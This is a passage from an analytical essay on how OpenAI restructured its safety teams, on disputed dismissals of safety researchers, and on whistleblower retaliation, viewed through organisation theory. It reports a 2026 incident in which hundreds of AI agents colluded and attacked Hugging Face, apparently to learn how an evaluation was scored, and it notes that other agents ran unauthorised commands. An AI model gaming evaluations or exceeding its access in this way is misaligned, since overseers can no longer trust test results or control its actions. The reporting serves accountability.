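OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks, and designed safeguards against it. In mid-August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after agents built on its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CTech's account of that report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the work continued, and existing groups took over subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk.

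OpenAI described the change in several ways. Greg Brockman, its president, spoke of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also called it streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling staff to drop "side quests". On 18 August, a spokesperson denied the central claim, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

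The two accounts overlap a good deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that nobody disputes the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each look after one area of risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, no longer runs it and now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ on whether specialists who are spread out in this way and share a boss still make up a team. To settle this, it would help a great deal to know whether Preparedness has a head and a budget, whether its members meet, and who makes the decision when a model reaches a dangerous threshold.

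When an earlier leader left Preparedness in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the work was already distributed across multiple teams. The *Financial Times* may therefore have presented an arrangement more than a year old as a sudden closure. Or, in July 2026, a loosely connected group may have lost the one person whose job was to see all of its work.

News outlets responded to the denial differently. Engadget changed its headline to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for inaccurate information and told readers that the only change was Scandinaro's. The Next Web left its article unchanged but added a note above it. In the note, it gave OpenAI's statement, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and said that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past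 Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, predates the denial and states as fact that the company "dissolved" the team.

Repetition in the press at first worked against OpenAI's management. Engadget and The Next Web both relied on one newspaper's report, and the word "disbanded" spread before OpenAI had replied. Journalists can establish a single account among the public as easily as a company can among its staff, and the first wording has an advantage even when others contest it.

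There is almost no evidence of what happened to the wording inside OpenAI. The *Financial Times* quoted one unnamed source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", and CTech reported that staff spoke of frustration and burnout. At least some people close to the company had not taken up the language of integration, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

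OpenAI's description may also be right, for reasons The Next Web sets out. In a central risk team, people who don't work on the models can end up writing warnings that are filed and forgotten. Specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed, and plenty of security departments have reorganised for that reason. In early August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed down its next model because its ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company calls critical. Somebody there could still act on a bad result, although OpenAI hasn't said who.

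The argument against placing safety assessors in product teams is that engineers have deadlines, so an assessor who reports to the head of safety but sits in a product team may find it harder to recommend a delay than one whose whole team exists to recommend delays. Staff also have reasons to be wary of the word "integration". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that a July merger of safety and research coincided with the head of safety's departure, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described the earlier closure of a seven-person team. That history makes distrust understandable, but it doesn't show that the latest explanation is false. A fair test would compare how many assessments led to a delay or a new safeguard before and after the change, but only OpenAI has those figures.

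### Who decides what researchers may publish

AI developers review their employees' papers before publication, as most companies with trade secrets do. There are some good reasons for this, since a paper could reveal a method to competitors or help a criminal misuse a model. But managers can also use the review to stop a paper because its conclusion is unwelcome, and an author may not be able to tell which reason applied.

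Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every important topic. Brundage thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but he had come to find them too restrictive.

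The same announcement contained a much harsher judgement, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". Brundage did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. If he was right, it was hardly impossible speech in du Plessis's sense, because managers could hear it and still take the speaker seriously. It may still have been difficult to publish under the company's name. Leaders can agree with a criticism in conversation but prefer not to publish it, and outsiders who read only the company's publications will then think the company is more confident than it is.

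A more serious allegation came from OpenAI's economic research team. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left that September after telling colleagues in a parting message that they were caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Wired's other sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. OpenAI disagreed, and said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the research.

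Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that a company that puts AI into the world is also responsible for outcomes, and should build solutions as well as publish on problems. The memo is the closest thing in the public record to a manager's official account of a dispute, written for staff. Its view of a company's purpose is defensible, but it also resembles Detert and Edmondson's rule about bringing data or a solution. An economist who followed the memo might drop a paper on job losses that had no clear remedy, without any reviewer having to reject it.

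These cases loosely fit the prediction about publication. One concerns AI policy in general and the other concerns jobs, and neither involves a paper on a particular safety setback. Former employees tend to remember a refusal as censorship, when the reviewer may have thought the paper was weak. AI developers could clear up much of this by publishing the number of papers staff submit each year, the number that reviewers hold back, and the reasons.

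A researcher who cannot publish at one company can easily leave and take the question to a university or a nonprofit. Brundage, for example, planned to keep working on AI policy after leaving. A former employee can argue in public that AI will destroy certain jobs, but can't use the company's internal records that might show whether this is already happening.

### Accounts of the July 2026 break-in

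The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of these events. OpenAI disclosed it and, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026), called it a "warning shot". The phrase is effective and does roughly what Sontag thought a famous photograph does. It conveys that the event mattered, that the damage was limited, and that the lesson concerns something worse that has not happened yet. It leaves out how many agents took part, what they were trying to do, and whether somebody should have prevented the attack.

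METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, answered two of those questions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A safety researcher might find that more worrying than ordinary cheating, because companies rely on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, and agents that know how a test is scored can behave well only for the test.

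METR's findings add to OpenAI's account more than they contradict it. OpenAI has itself published embarrassing details. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes the company's statement that five agents had run commands on its research computers on 19 July. A management determined to hide the episode would have left that out. Outside investigators do partly depend on the company, since it holds the records of what its agents wrote while working.

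California gave a third description in November, when it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Calling the attack "foreseeable" assigns blame that the term "warning shot" avoids. By then, members of Congress had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers, and the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for a legal duty to disclose such attacks. Four months after the event, the public still had competing accounts from OpenAI, an evaluator, a state government and the victim.

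The words OpenAI's own staff use for the attack are unknown. They could come out in the lawsuit if the court makes the company hand over internal messages. Messages from July and early August would be the most useful, since a company's lawyers have good reason to make everyone use the same words once it faces a lawsuit. Uniform language after that point would be weak evidence of identity or disgust.

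### How other versions survive

Theranos hid its main problem for more than ten years. In the OpenAI cases, a rival account appeared within weeks, and sometimes at once. Someone talked to the *Financial Times*, and Brundage, a departing employee, announced in a social media post that OpenAI was dissolving the AGI readiness team, so that news didn't come from a press office. Staff at AI developers know journalists, write newsletters and have friends at competing companies, which makes it difficult for managers to control what outsiders believe.

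Departures may help a company settle internally on one account of an event, because people who leave take their memory of the argument with them, and those who disliked the official version are probably more likely to go. Twelve executives left OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. The remaining staff could then converge on management's wording without anyone teaching it to them or punishing alternatives. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to prefer "streamlining" to "disbanded" before a stock market listing that might value OpenAI at around $1 trillion, according to CTech.

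This complicates the prediction for highly paid staff. The public will probably hear several accounts of a setback at an AI developer early on, while the people who work there may hear fewer over time. Someone who joins OpenAI in 2027 will learn about the July attack mainly from colleagues, many of whom will have joined after it, but they can also read METR's findings.

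## How the person who objects becomes the problem

After a company has settled on one account of an event, an employee may keep giving a different one. Colleagues can respond by re-examining the event, or they can start discussing the employee. According to the theory of abjection, discussing the employee turns them into a deject, someone who embodies what the organisation rejects.

An AI developer may be justified in investigating a person who raises a concern. A tester can be right that a model is dangerous and also have copied files without permission. The theory of abjection claims only that an inquiry into the person replaces an inquiry into the concern.

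### An inquiry that changed its subject

In *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver (2018) describe a man they call Peter, a senior executive in charge of risk at a large British bank. Peter's team examined the culture of the bank's departments and found dangerous risk-taking, particularly in sales. He wrote repeated reports, tried to raise the problem with the board, and was assured that the bank would deal with it. When he came back from a holiday in September 2005, he learned that the bank had made him redundant.

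Peter brought a case, arguing that the bank had illegally fired him for whistleblowing. An independent report followed, although the bank's own audit firm wrote it. The report was officially about the practices Peter had described, but it focused on Peter himself and concluded that he was unreasonable, overly emotional and difficult to work with.

Peter's job, like a safety researcher's, was to find risks, and older research suggests that this should have protected him. In that research, retaliation depends on the balance of power between the employee and the people accused. It is less likely when the employee is senior, has support from colleagues, or has a job, such as auditing, in which reporting problems is expected. It is more likely when the employee goes to outsiders, when the wrongdoing has become part of how the organisation works, or when the report threatens the organisation's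 legitimacy.

If this older view is right, safety staff at AI developers should be fairly secure when they give a manager a bad test result, and much less secure when they discuss it with outsiders or question the business itself. This prediction doesn't depend on disgust or identity. Kenny and colleagues accept that power can work this way, but think the older view leaves out how retaliation changes what people believe about themselves.

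### When distress becomes evidence

Two of the three researchers interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe, and a psychiatrist who had worked with whistleblowers. They interviewed two people twice, and found people through online searches, advocacy groups and introductions from earlier interviewees. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and people told their stories in their own words. More than a quarter of the text the researchers coded was about how retaliation had affected people's well-being.

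Several interviewees thought others had used their mental health to discredit them. Tudor, a former bank employee, said the bank sent him to experts who wrote reports for legal cases rather than to clinicians. Ernst had revealed that a Swiss bank's Caribbean subsidiary helped clients evade tax. He said prosecutors demanded three psychological evaluations by court-appointed psychiatrists, which he refused because he could not bring a lawyer or his own psychologist. That demand came from the state rather than the bank, though a court did reprimand the bank for intimidating his family.

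Kenny and colleagues describe how people who lose their job and their colleagues, and then face a long legal fight, often become anxious and have trouble sleeping. Their employer can then cite the anxiety as a reason to doubt what they reported. Peter and Ernst learned to hide their anger because any outburst could count against them. But employees who want compensation for the harm have to describe their symptoms in court, which supports the employer's claim that they are unstable. Tudor, Peter and another interviewee, Michael, eventually accepted settlements.

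Michael had reported money laundering at an American firm. After it fired him, he avoided most of his former colleagues to keep managers from questioning them about what he had said. At home he went over the case all day, and he said he became self-obsessed and somewhat paranoid. His isolation did not require anyone to shun him, so he is closer to Kristeva's original deject, who does much of the separating personally, than to the outcast of later organisation studies.

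The researchers did not interview the employers, so the study's account of motives is based on what the interviewees inferred. People whose employers thanked them for a report may never think of themselves as whistleblowers, and a search for that word would miss them. The researchers also admit that they may have influenced the result. In their first analysis, they classified every kind of stress as "mental health", and they invited a psychiatrist to speak at a workshop for interviewees.

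None of the AI developers discussed below has publicly questioned a dismissed employee's mental health, but secrecy could create a similar trap. A researcher who distrusts management might start using disappearing messages, which the company could then cite as proof that the researcher had always been untrustworthy.

### What whistleblowers lose and what they keep

Du Plessis used "impossible speech" for criticism that employees may never think of. Kenny (2017), in *Censored*, had earlier applied the term to what whistleblowers in finance did say. Kenny studied people who were shut out of their profession after speaking out about corruption. They had broken a norm about acceptable speech, which recruiters and colleagues enforced. Kenny interviewed finance whistleblowers from Britain, Ireland, the United States and Switzerland for a later book, according to The Whistle, the newsletter of Whistleblowers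 Australia.

Kenny rejects the view that whistleblowers are passive victims. The people in the study also drew boundaries between themselves and "unethical" colleagues who had kept quiet. This complicates any account of abjection, because people who know that a colleague thinks them unethical have an ordinary reason to avoid that colleague. To show that the group started the exclusion, a researcher would need to know who withdrew from whom, and when.

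*Whistleblower subjectivities* (Kenny, Fotaki and Vandekerckhove, 2018), part of the same research programme, found that whistleblowers often stayed passionately attached to the norms of their organisation or profession, even after severe reprisals. The paper disputes the idea of the whistleblower as a fearless truth-teller who is independent of the organisation, and concludes that whistleblowers need practical and material help more than admiration.

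An AI researcher whose sense of self depends on working at OpenAI loses that sense of self when dismissed, whereas one who identifies with AI safety as a field can usually go on working in it. The exclusion from recruitment that Kenny found in finance should therefore be weaker for AI researchers, at least as long as other employers want their skills.

Reprisals also affect bystanders. Kenny (2023), in *Constructing unknowers, destroying whistleblowers*, argues that whistleblowing works against organised ignorance, and that violent reprisals can silence others. This effect gives an employer a reason to treat a critic harshly even if it has no interest in that particular person.

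### Why colleagues might hate someone they agree with

Most research on the psychology of whistleblowing has looked at the whistleblower's principles and motives. In a 2020 essay published by FETL, a British trust for leadership in further education, leadership professor Mark Stein asked instead why colleagues so often hate the whistleblower. Stein argues that the whistleblower represents the colleagues' own "lost good self". They once hoped to be the kind of person who would object, but gave up that hope to get through the working day. Someone who does object reminds them of that hope, and they find it easier to hate that person than to feel guilty.

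Stein developed the idea from the crisis at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that staff were falsifying waiting times to meet a target. She told the later public inquiry that colleagues had threatened her and that she became too afraid to walk to her car alone after dark, though most of those colleagues had presumably gone into nursing to look after people.

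The argument resembles Kristeva's, since in both the hated thing is a disowned part of oneself. A single crisis isn't enough to establish such an argument, though it can illustrate it. Nurses who had falsified records could lose their jobs and their professional registration, so fear alone might explain the threats. But if Stein is right, the greatest hostility should come from colleagues who share the whistleblower's ideals and have kept quiet, including those with nothing to hide, which fear alone wouldn't predict. At an AI developer, those colleagues would be other safety researchers rather than sales staff.

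Theorists of shunning start from the organisation's contradictions rather than from guilt. A company may promise both to be careful and to release its models before its competitors do. Someone whose work brings these promises into conflict has to keep raising the problem, and colleagues come to see that person as negative or hard to work with. Once they stop inviting the person to meetings, the contradiction seems to have gone too, because they have come to treat a conflict between the company's aims as a fault in that person's personality.

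Some people are hard to work with, and a few of them choose jobs in which they can object to things. Looking at what happened to the next person in the job would help show whether the person or the job was the problem. If colleagues soon described a successor with a different temperament in the same words, the problem was probably the job.

### Seven disputed departures at Google and OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about dismissals at AI developers comes from journalists and from the two sides' statements. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) both retell reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Chan's Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI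 risks* (2026) include statements from OpenAI and the researchers on the three most recent cases. No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on any of the seven cases.

| Employee | Concern | Raised with | Employer's stated reason | Employee's account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Large language models could repeat bias and use a lot of energy | Managers, through a research paper; colleagues, in an email about diversity | She had offered to resign, and the email was unsuitable for a manager | She had not resigned; Google fired her | Conference reviewers accepted the paper |
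| Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru; race and gender inequity | Google's management; the public | She moved confidential files and colleagues' private data out of the company | She was trying to raise concerns about inequity and Gebru's firing | No outside finding about the files |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Poor protection of OpenAI's secrets against spies | Colleagues, then the board | Leaking information | He had shared a harmless document, and his security memo turned a warning into a dismissal | No outside finding about the document |
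| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Minors' access to sexual content in ChatGPT; child-exploitation material | People inside OpenAI | Sexual discrimination against a male colleague | The accusation is "absolutely false" | The *Journal*'s sources say she raised the concerns; nothing public about the complaint |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | People could lose the ability to monitor AI models | Colleagues, other companies and outside safety groups | Breaking rules on sensitive information | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to safety groups; he shared no company secrets | Reports of Signal chats, but no published finding about their contents |
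| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, October 2026 | The same, and the Hugging Face attack | Colleagues; METR, as part of his job | Breaking rules on sensitive information | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR and gave no details | METR declined to comment |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | AI development is moving too fast for safety work | Colleagues | Breaking rules on sensitive information | OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work | No public record of her access |

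### From a paper to an email

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. In an email to an internal group, she also criticised the company's record on diversity and told colleagues to stop writing documents about it, saying they made no difference. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because of the email.

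The dispute began with a technical paper, but Google ended it over the tone of an email. A theory of abjection predicts this change of subject, although Google also criticised the paper. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. The conference reviewers who accepted it disagreed, but they were not in a position to judge whether a manager may tell staff to stop work on a company programme.

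Google may have had other motives. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in technology companies in which executives support an ethics or safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows. Such a company would find a critical paper inconvenient whoever wrote it.

Mitchell's case followed from Gebru's. According to press reports, Mitchell had used a script to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. An employee who wants to prove mistreatment needs documents, which nearly always belong to the employer. To a security department, a script that searches an employee's email and copies files looks much like theft, whatever the reason for it.

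### A memo and an accusation of discrimination

The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. The alleged leak was a planning document that he had shared months earlier with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered confidential. He said OpenAI questioned him about his loyalty to the company before dismissing him. He also said OpenAI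 had told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo.

OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's account, and notes of the dismissal meeting could settle the point. If somebody did say what he reports, OpenAI itself named the memo as the reason for the harsher penalty.

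Beiermeister's case is harder to judge. She was the vice president in charge of product policy, and Newser reports that she had doubts about an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content for consenting adults. OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" and praised her work. A company turning someone into a deject would be unlikely to praise them in public, although departure statements are often polite. Other staff and members of an outside advisory council on well-being also opposed the plan. If they kept their positions, opposition alone doesn't explain why she lost her job.

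An accusation of discrimination reflects on an employee's character more than an accusation of leaking does, and it can damage their reputation even if it is false. But a colleague may have made a sincere complaint, and OpenAI could not ignore it just because the accused employee had also criticised a product. OpenAI also could not publish the evidence without exposing that colleague.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

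In September 2026, an article said that the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

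In this version, the investigation began with a leak rather than a safety complaint, which favours OpenAI. The company also had good reason to worry about its secrets, since an OpenAI engineer was soon charged with bugging an executive meeting room, which the engineer denies. But the suspicion fell on people who had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible. An honest investigator would have noticed that they had a motive to leak news of a less visible design, but the leak would also have been convenient for a manager who wanted to get rid of them. It would help to know how many other people had access to the design, and whether the security team also asked to see their phones.

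The three's use of disappearing messages is weak evidence either way, because people use them to hide wrongdoing but security-conscious people also use them routinely. The deleted messages themselves can no longer prove or disprove the charge.

The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had tried to get the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox when she no longer needed it. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The differences make a general statement about "sensitive information"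 hard to check, but they don't show that OpenAI invented its reasons, because three people can break the same rule in different ways.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

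If OpenAI's managers agreed with the recommendations, the recommendations were not impossible speech. The managers accepted what the three had said but objected to how the three had behaved. They may have meant this sincerely, or agreeing may have been an easy way to stop discussing the concern while the company discredits the people who raised it. OpenAI's later conduct, particularly whether it gives METR the same access in the next investigation, will be better evidence than the memo. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The letter asks a former employer to keep its own promises, which fits the lasting attachment that Kenny, Fotaki and Vandekerckhove describe, though people without that attachment might write the same letter because it was likely to persuade.

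Wang also wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three researchers. This is the closest the case comes to the making of a deject, and so far the only evidence is her word. Dated messages would show whether colleagues who had respected the researchers' judgement in August were calling them unreliable in October, and who said so first.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing the *New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI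 was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The letter doesn't identify those two employees or connect them with the dismissals. It relies largely on press reports, so it is not independent evidence of retaliation. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply from OpenAI was publicly known by early December.

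### What would count as evidence of retaliation

A list of dismissed critics can't show on its own whether critics are more likely than other staff to lose their jobs. In an invented example, an AI developer has 5,000 staff, 100 of whom managers know as critics of its safety practices. In one year it dismisses 13 people for mishandling information, three of them critics. That is 3% of the critics and about 0.2% of everyone else, so a critic was roughly 15 times as likely to be dismissed. If the company had picked 13 people at random, three or more would have been critics only about once in 500 tries.

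Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, but retaliation is not the only one left. Critics may share more information with outsiders, because they work with evaluators or want a second opinion. Suppose 60 of the critics regularly send work material to people outside the company, and only 200 of the other 4,900 staff do:

| | Critics | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 100 | 4,900 |
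| Dismissed for mishandling information | 3 | 10 |
| Dismissed, as a share of the group | 3% | 0.2% |
| Regularly share material with outsiders | 60 | 200 |
| Dismissals per 100 people who share | 5 | 5 |

If all 13 dismissed employees had shared material, the difference disappears. In that case, critics lost their jobs more often because more of them did something that can lead to dismissal.

Sharing material is often allowed, so the best comparison is between critics and other staff who broke the same rule equally seriously. Suppose an auditor finds that four critics and 100 other employees sent similar confidential documents to outsiders without permission. If the company dismissed three of the critics and ten of the others, it dismissed 75% of the critics and 10% of the others. Even with so few critics, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries. If the auditor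 had instead found 12 critics and 40 others, and the company had dismissed three critics and ten others, it would have dismissed a quarter of each group, and the comparison would give no sign of retaliation.

The auditor has to look for violations in the same way among all staff. A company that searches only its critics' phones will find mostly critics' violations, and can then truthfully say that it punished every violation it knew about. The retaliation would then be in its choice of whom to search. The auditor should also count as critics only those who had criticised the company before the investigation began, because many people criticise an employer publicly only after it has fired them.

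A company can enforce a rule evenly and still remove mostly critics if the rule forbids informal contact with safety organisations while the company tolerates the same openness with investors or recruiters. An auditor would therefore have to compare how the company treated staff who shared material with safety organisations and staff who shared equally sensitive material with other outsiders.

No AI developer has published figures of this kind, but the public record gives some indication of how many critics there are. According to NPR, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, using Wang's word, "pacing". If most of them still have their jobs, signing a letter is not enough to get someone dismissed. Unlike a typical signatory, Balesni and Korbak worked closely with outside evaluators. The older research on the balance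 of power would lead us to expect retaliation in that kind of work, which also gives an employee the most opportunities to break a rule about confidential information.

A manager can calmly decide to retaliate because a critic is too much trouble, so proof of retaliation would not prove abjection. Abjection should show in colleagues who gain nothing from the dismissal. A researcher could look for it by comparing what those colleagues wrote about the critic in performance reviews before and after the critic raised the concern.

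## How a safety post becomes impossible to stay in

An employer can push somebody out without dismissing them. The employee keeps a title and a salary, but the budget shrinks, test results arrive late, and managers make decisions in meetings that the employee only hears about afterwards. Eventually, resigning seems like the only sensible option. Outsiders see a voluntary departure, often with a friendly farewell message.

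Such a post is uninhabitable, in the sense borrowed from Butler. A small budget alone doesn't make a post uninhabitable, because the head of a two-person safety team can still have great influence if managers wait for that person's opinion before a release. The head of a team of fifty has little influence if managers have stopped reading the team's reports.

### When correction fails

Many studies of control at work draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described discipline as watching people, comparing them with a norm and correcting those who fall short. An annual performance review does all three. According to *The exclusion of deviant employees* (2025), researchers have mostly studied how employees conform to norms, resist them or adapt to them, and have paid less attention to cases where correction fails and the employee is excluded.

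Managers are unlikely to succeed in correcting safety staff, because the behaviour they might want to correct is part of the job. At an AI developer that values speed, a safety lead who keeps asking for more time is doing the job well but breaking the norm. Managers might start with persuasion, asking for shorter tests or adding "helps teams launch on time" to the lead's objectives. If that changes nothing, dismissing the lead would look bad, and ending the tests would look worse. Even with no plan to drive the lead out, managers would find it easier to consult somebody more accommodating, settle the release date at an earlier meeting, or give the next batch of chips to another team.

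*Troubling organizational violence with Judith Butler* (Kenny and Fanchini, 2024) examines how people who break an organisation's norms make sense of what it does to them, using whistleblowers' accounts of reprisals in financial services. A particular person, the "you" who had done the harm, was critical to these accounts. Kenny and Fanchini propose the term "aggression-troubling" for an awareness of how vulnerable people are to one another in such situations, how ideas of what is normal contribute to the harm, and how someone might disrupt those ideas. They do not suggest that power relations are easy to overturn.

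If AI developers exclude safety staff in this way, safety roles would lose resources or authority before the people in them left. Those people would say that they could not do the job, rather than that someone had forbidden them to speak. If they resemble the finance whistleblowers, they would also have a particular person in mind. OpenAI is the obvious place to test this, because it has repeatedly closed or reorganised safety teams since 2024 and several of their leaders have left.

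### Superalignment and the promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led about 20 staff. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Most of his complaint was about working conditions. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for compute, and had found it increasingly hard to get its research done. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. TechCrunch reported,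 citing a team member, that OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

No other case at OpenAI matches the prediction so closely. The shortage came before the resignation, and Leike described work that he could not do properly. But he gave no figures, and the promise was vaguer than "20% of compute" suggests. It applied to the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, not to later growth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity then and doubled it every year. By July 2027 it would have 1,600 units. A fifth of the original capacity would be 20 units, or 1.25% of the total, whereas a fifth of the 2027 capacity would be 320. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while the team's share shrank to almost nothing. The promise also covered four years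 without saying how much the team would get in the first, so refusals in the first ten months could have made the job impossible without breaking the promise.

Sutskever left the same week as Leike, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. At the time, departing staff could lose their shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, so his praise is weak evidence and Leike's criticism deserves more weight.

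Leike blamed "OpenAI leadership" and named no individual, unlike the whistleblowers in Kenny and Fanchini's study. But anonymous sources told Vox that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman, and one described trust "collapsing bit by bit". Leike may have had a particular person in mind and thought it unwise to say so in public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most valuable work, were increasingly marginalised. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems and considered "rigorous debate" about the risks crucial. This reply does not contradict Kokotajlo, because a company can build safe systems and debate their risks while its safety researchers lose influence.

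### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team, which closed in October 2024, fits the prediction badly. OpenAI broke up the team after its leader, Brundage, resigned, so there is no sign that he left because the company had taken the team from him. He also complained about limits on publishing, although under the prediction people who leave should not complain about limits on speech. TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning* reports that he left to be independent. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

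Brundage's job may have been frustrating in another way. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought OpenAI's leaders already agreed that the company was unready for AGI. If everyone accepts an adviser's warnings but nothing changes, the adviser may wonder what the job is for, although Brundage did not give this as his reason for leaving.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced Joshua Achiam as its leader in September 2024. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Achiam resigned in July, about five months later, after nine years at the company.

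Achiam lost his team and then left, which is the order the prediction requires. His new title could have been a promotion, a consolation or a job he had asked for. The job's budget, and whether managers consulted him about releases, would show which. The second half of the prediction is untested without Achiam's own account of the job.

It is also unclear how much safety work OpenAI gave up by closing the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, and Ropek quotes OpenAI as saying its purpose was to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Platformer, which broke the news, wrote that OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission. A team of seven promoting a mission would not replace twenty technical researchers, so the larger loss may have happened in 2024.

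### Heidecke and the new reporting lines

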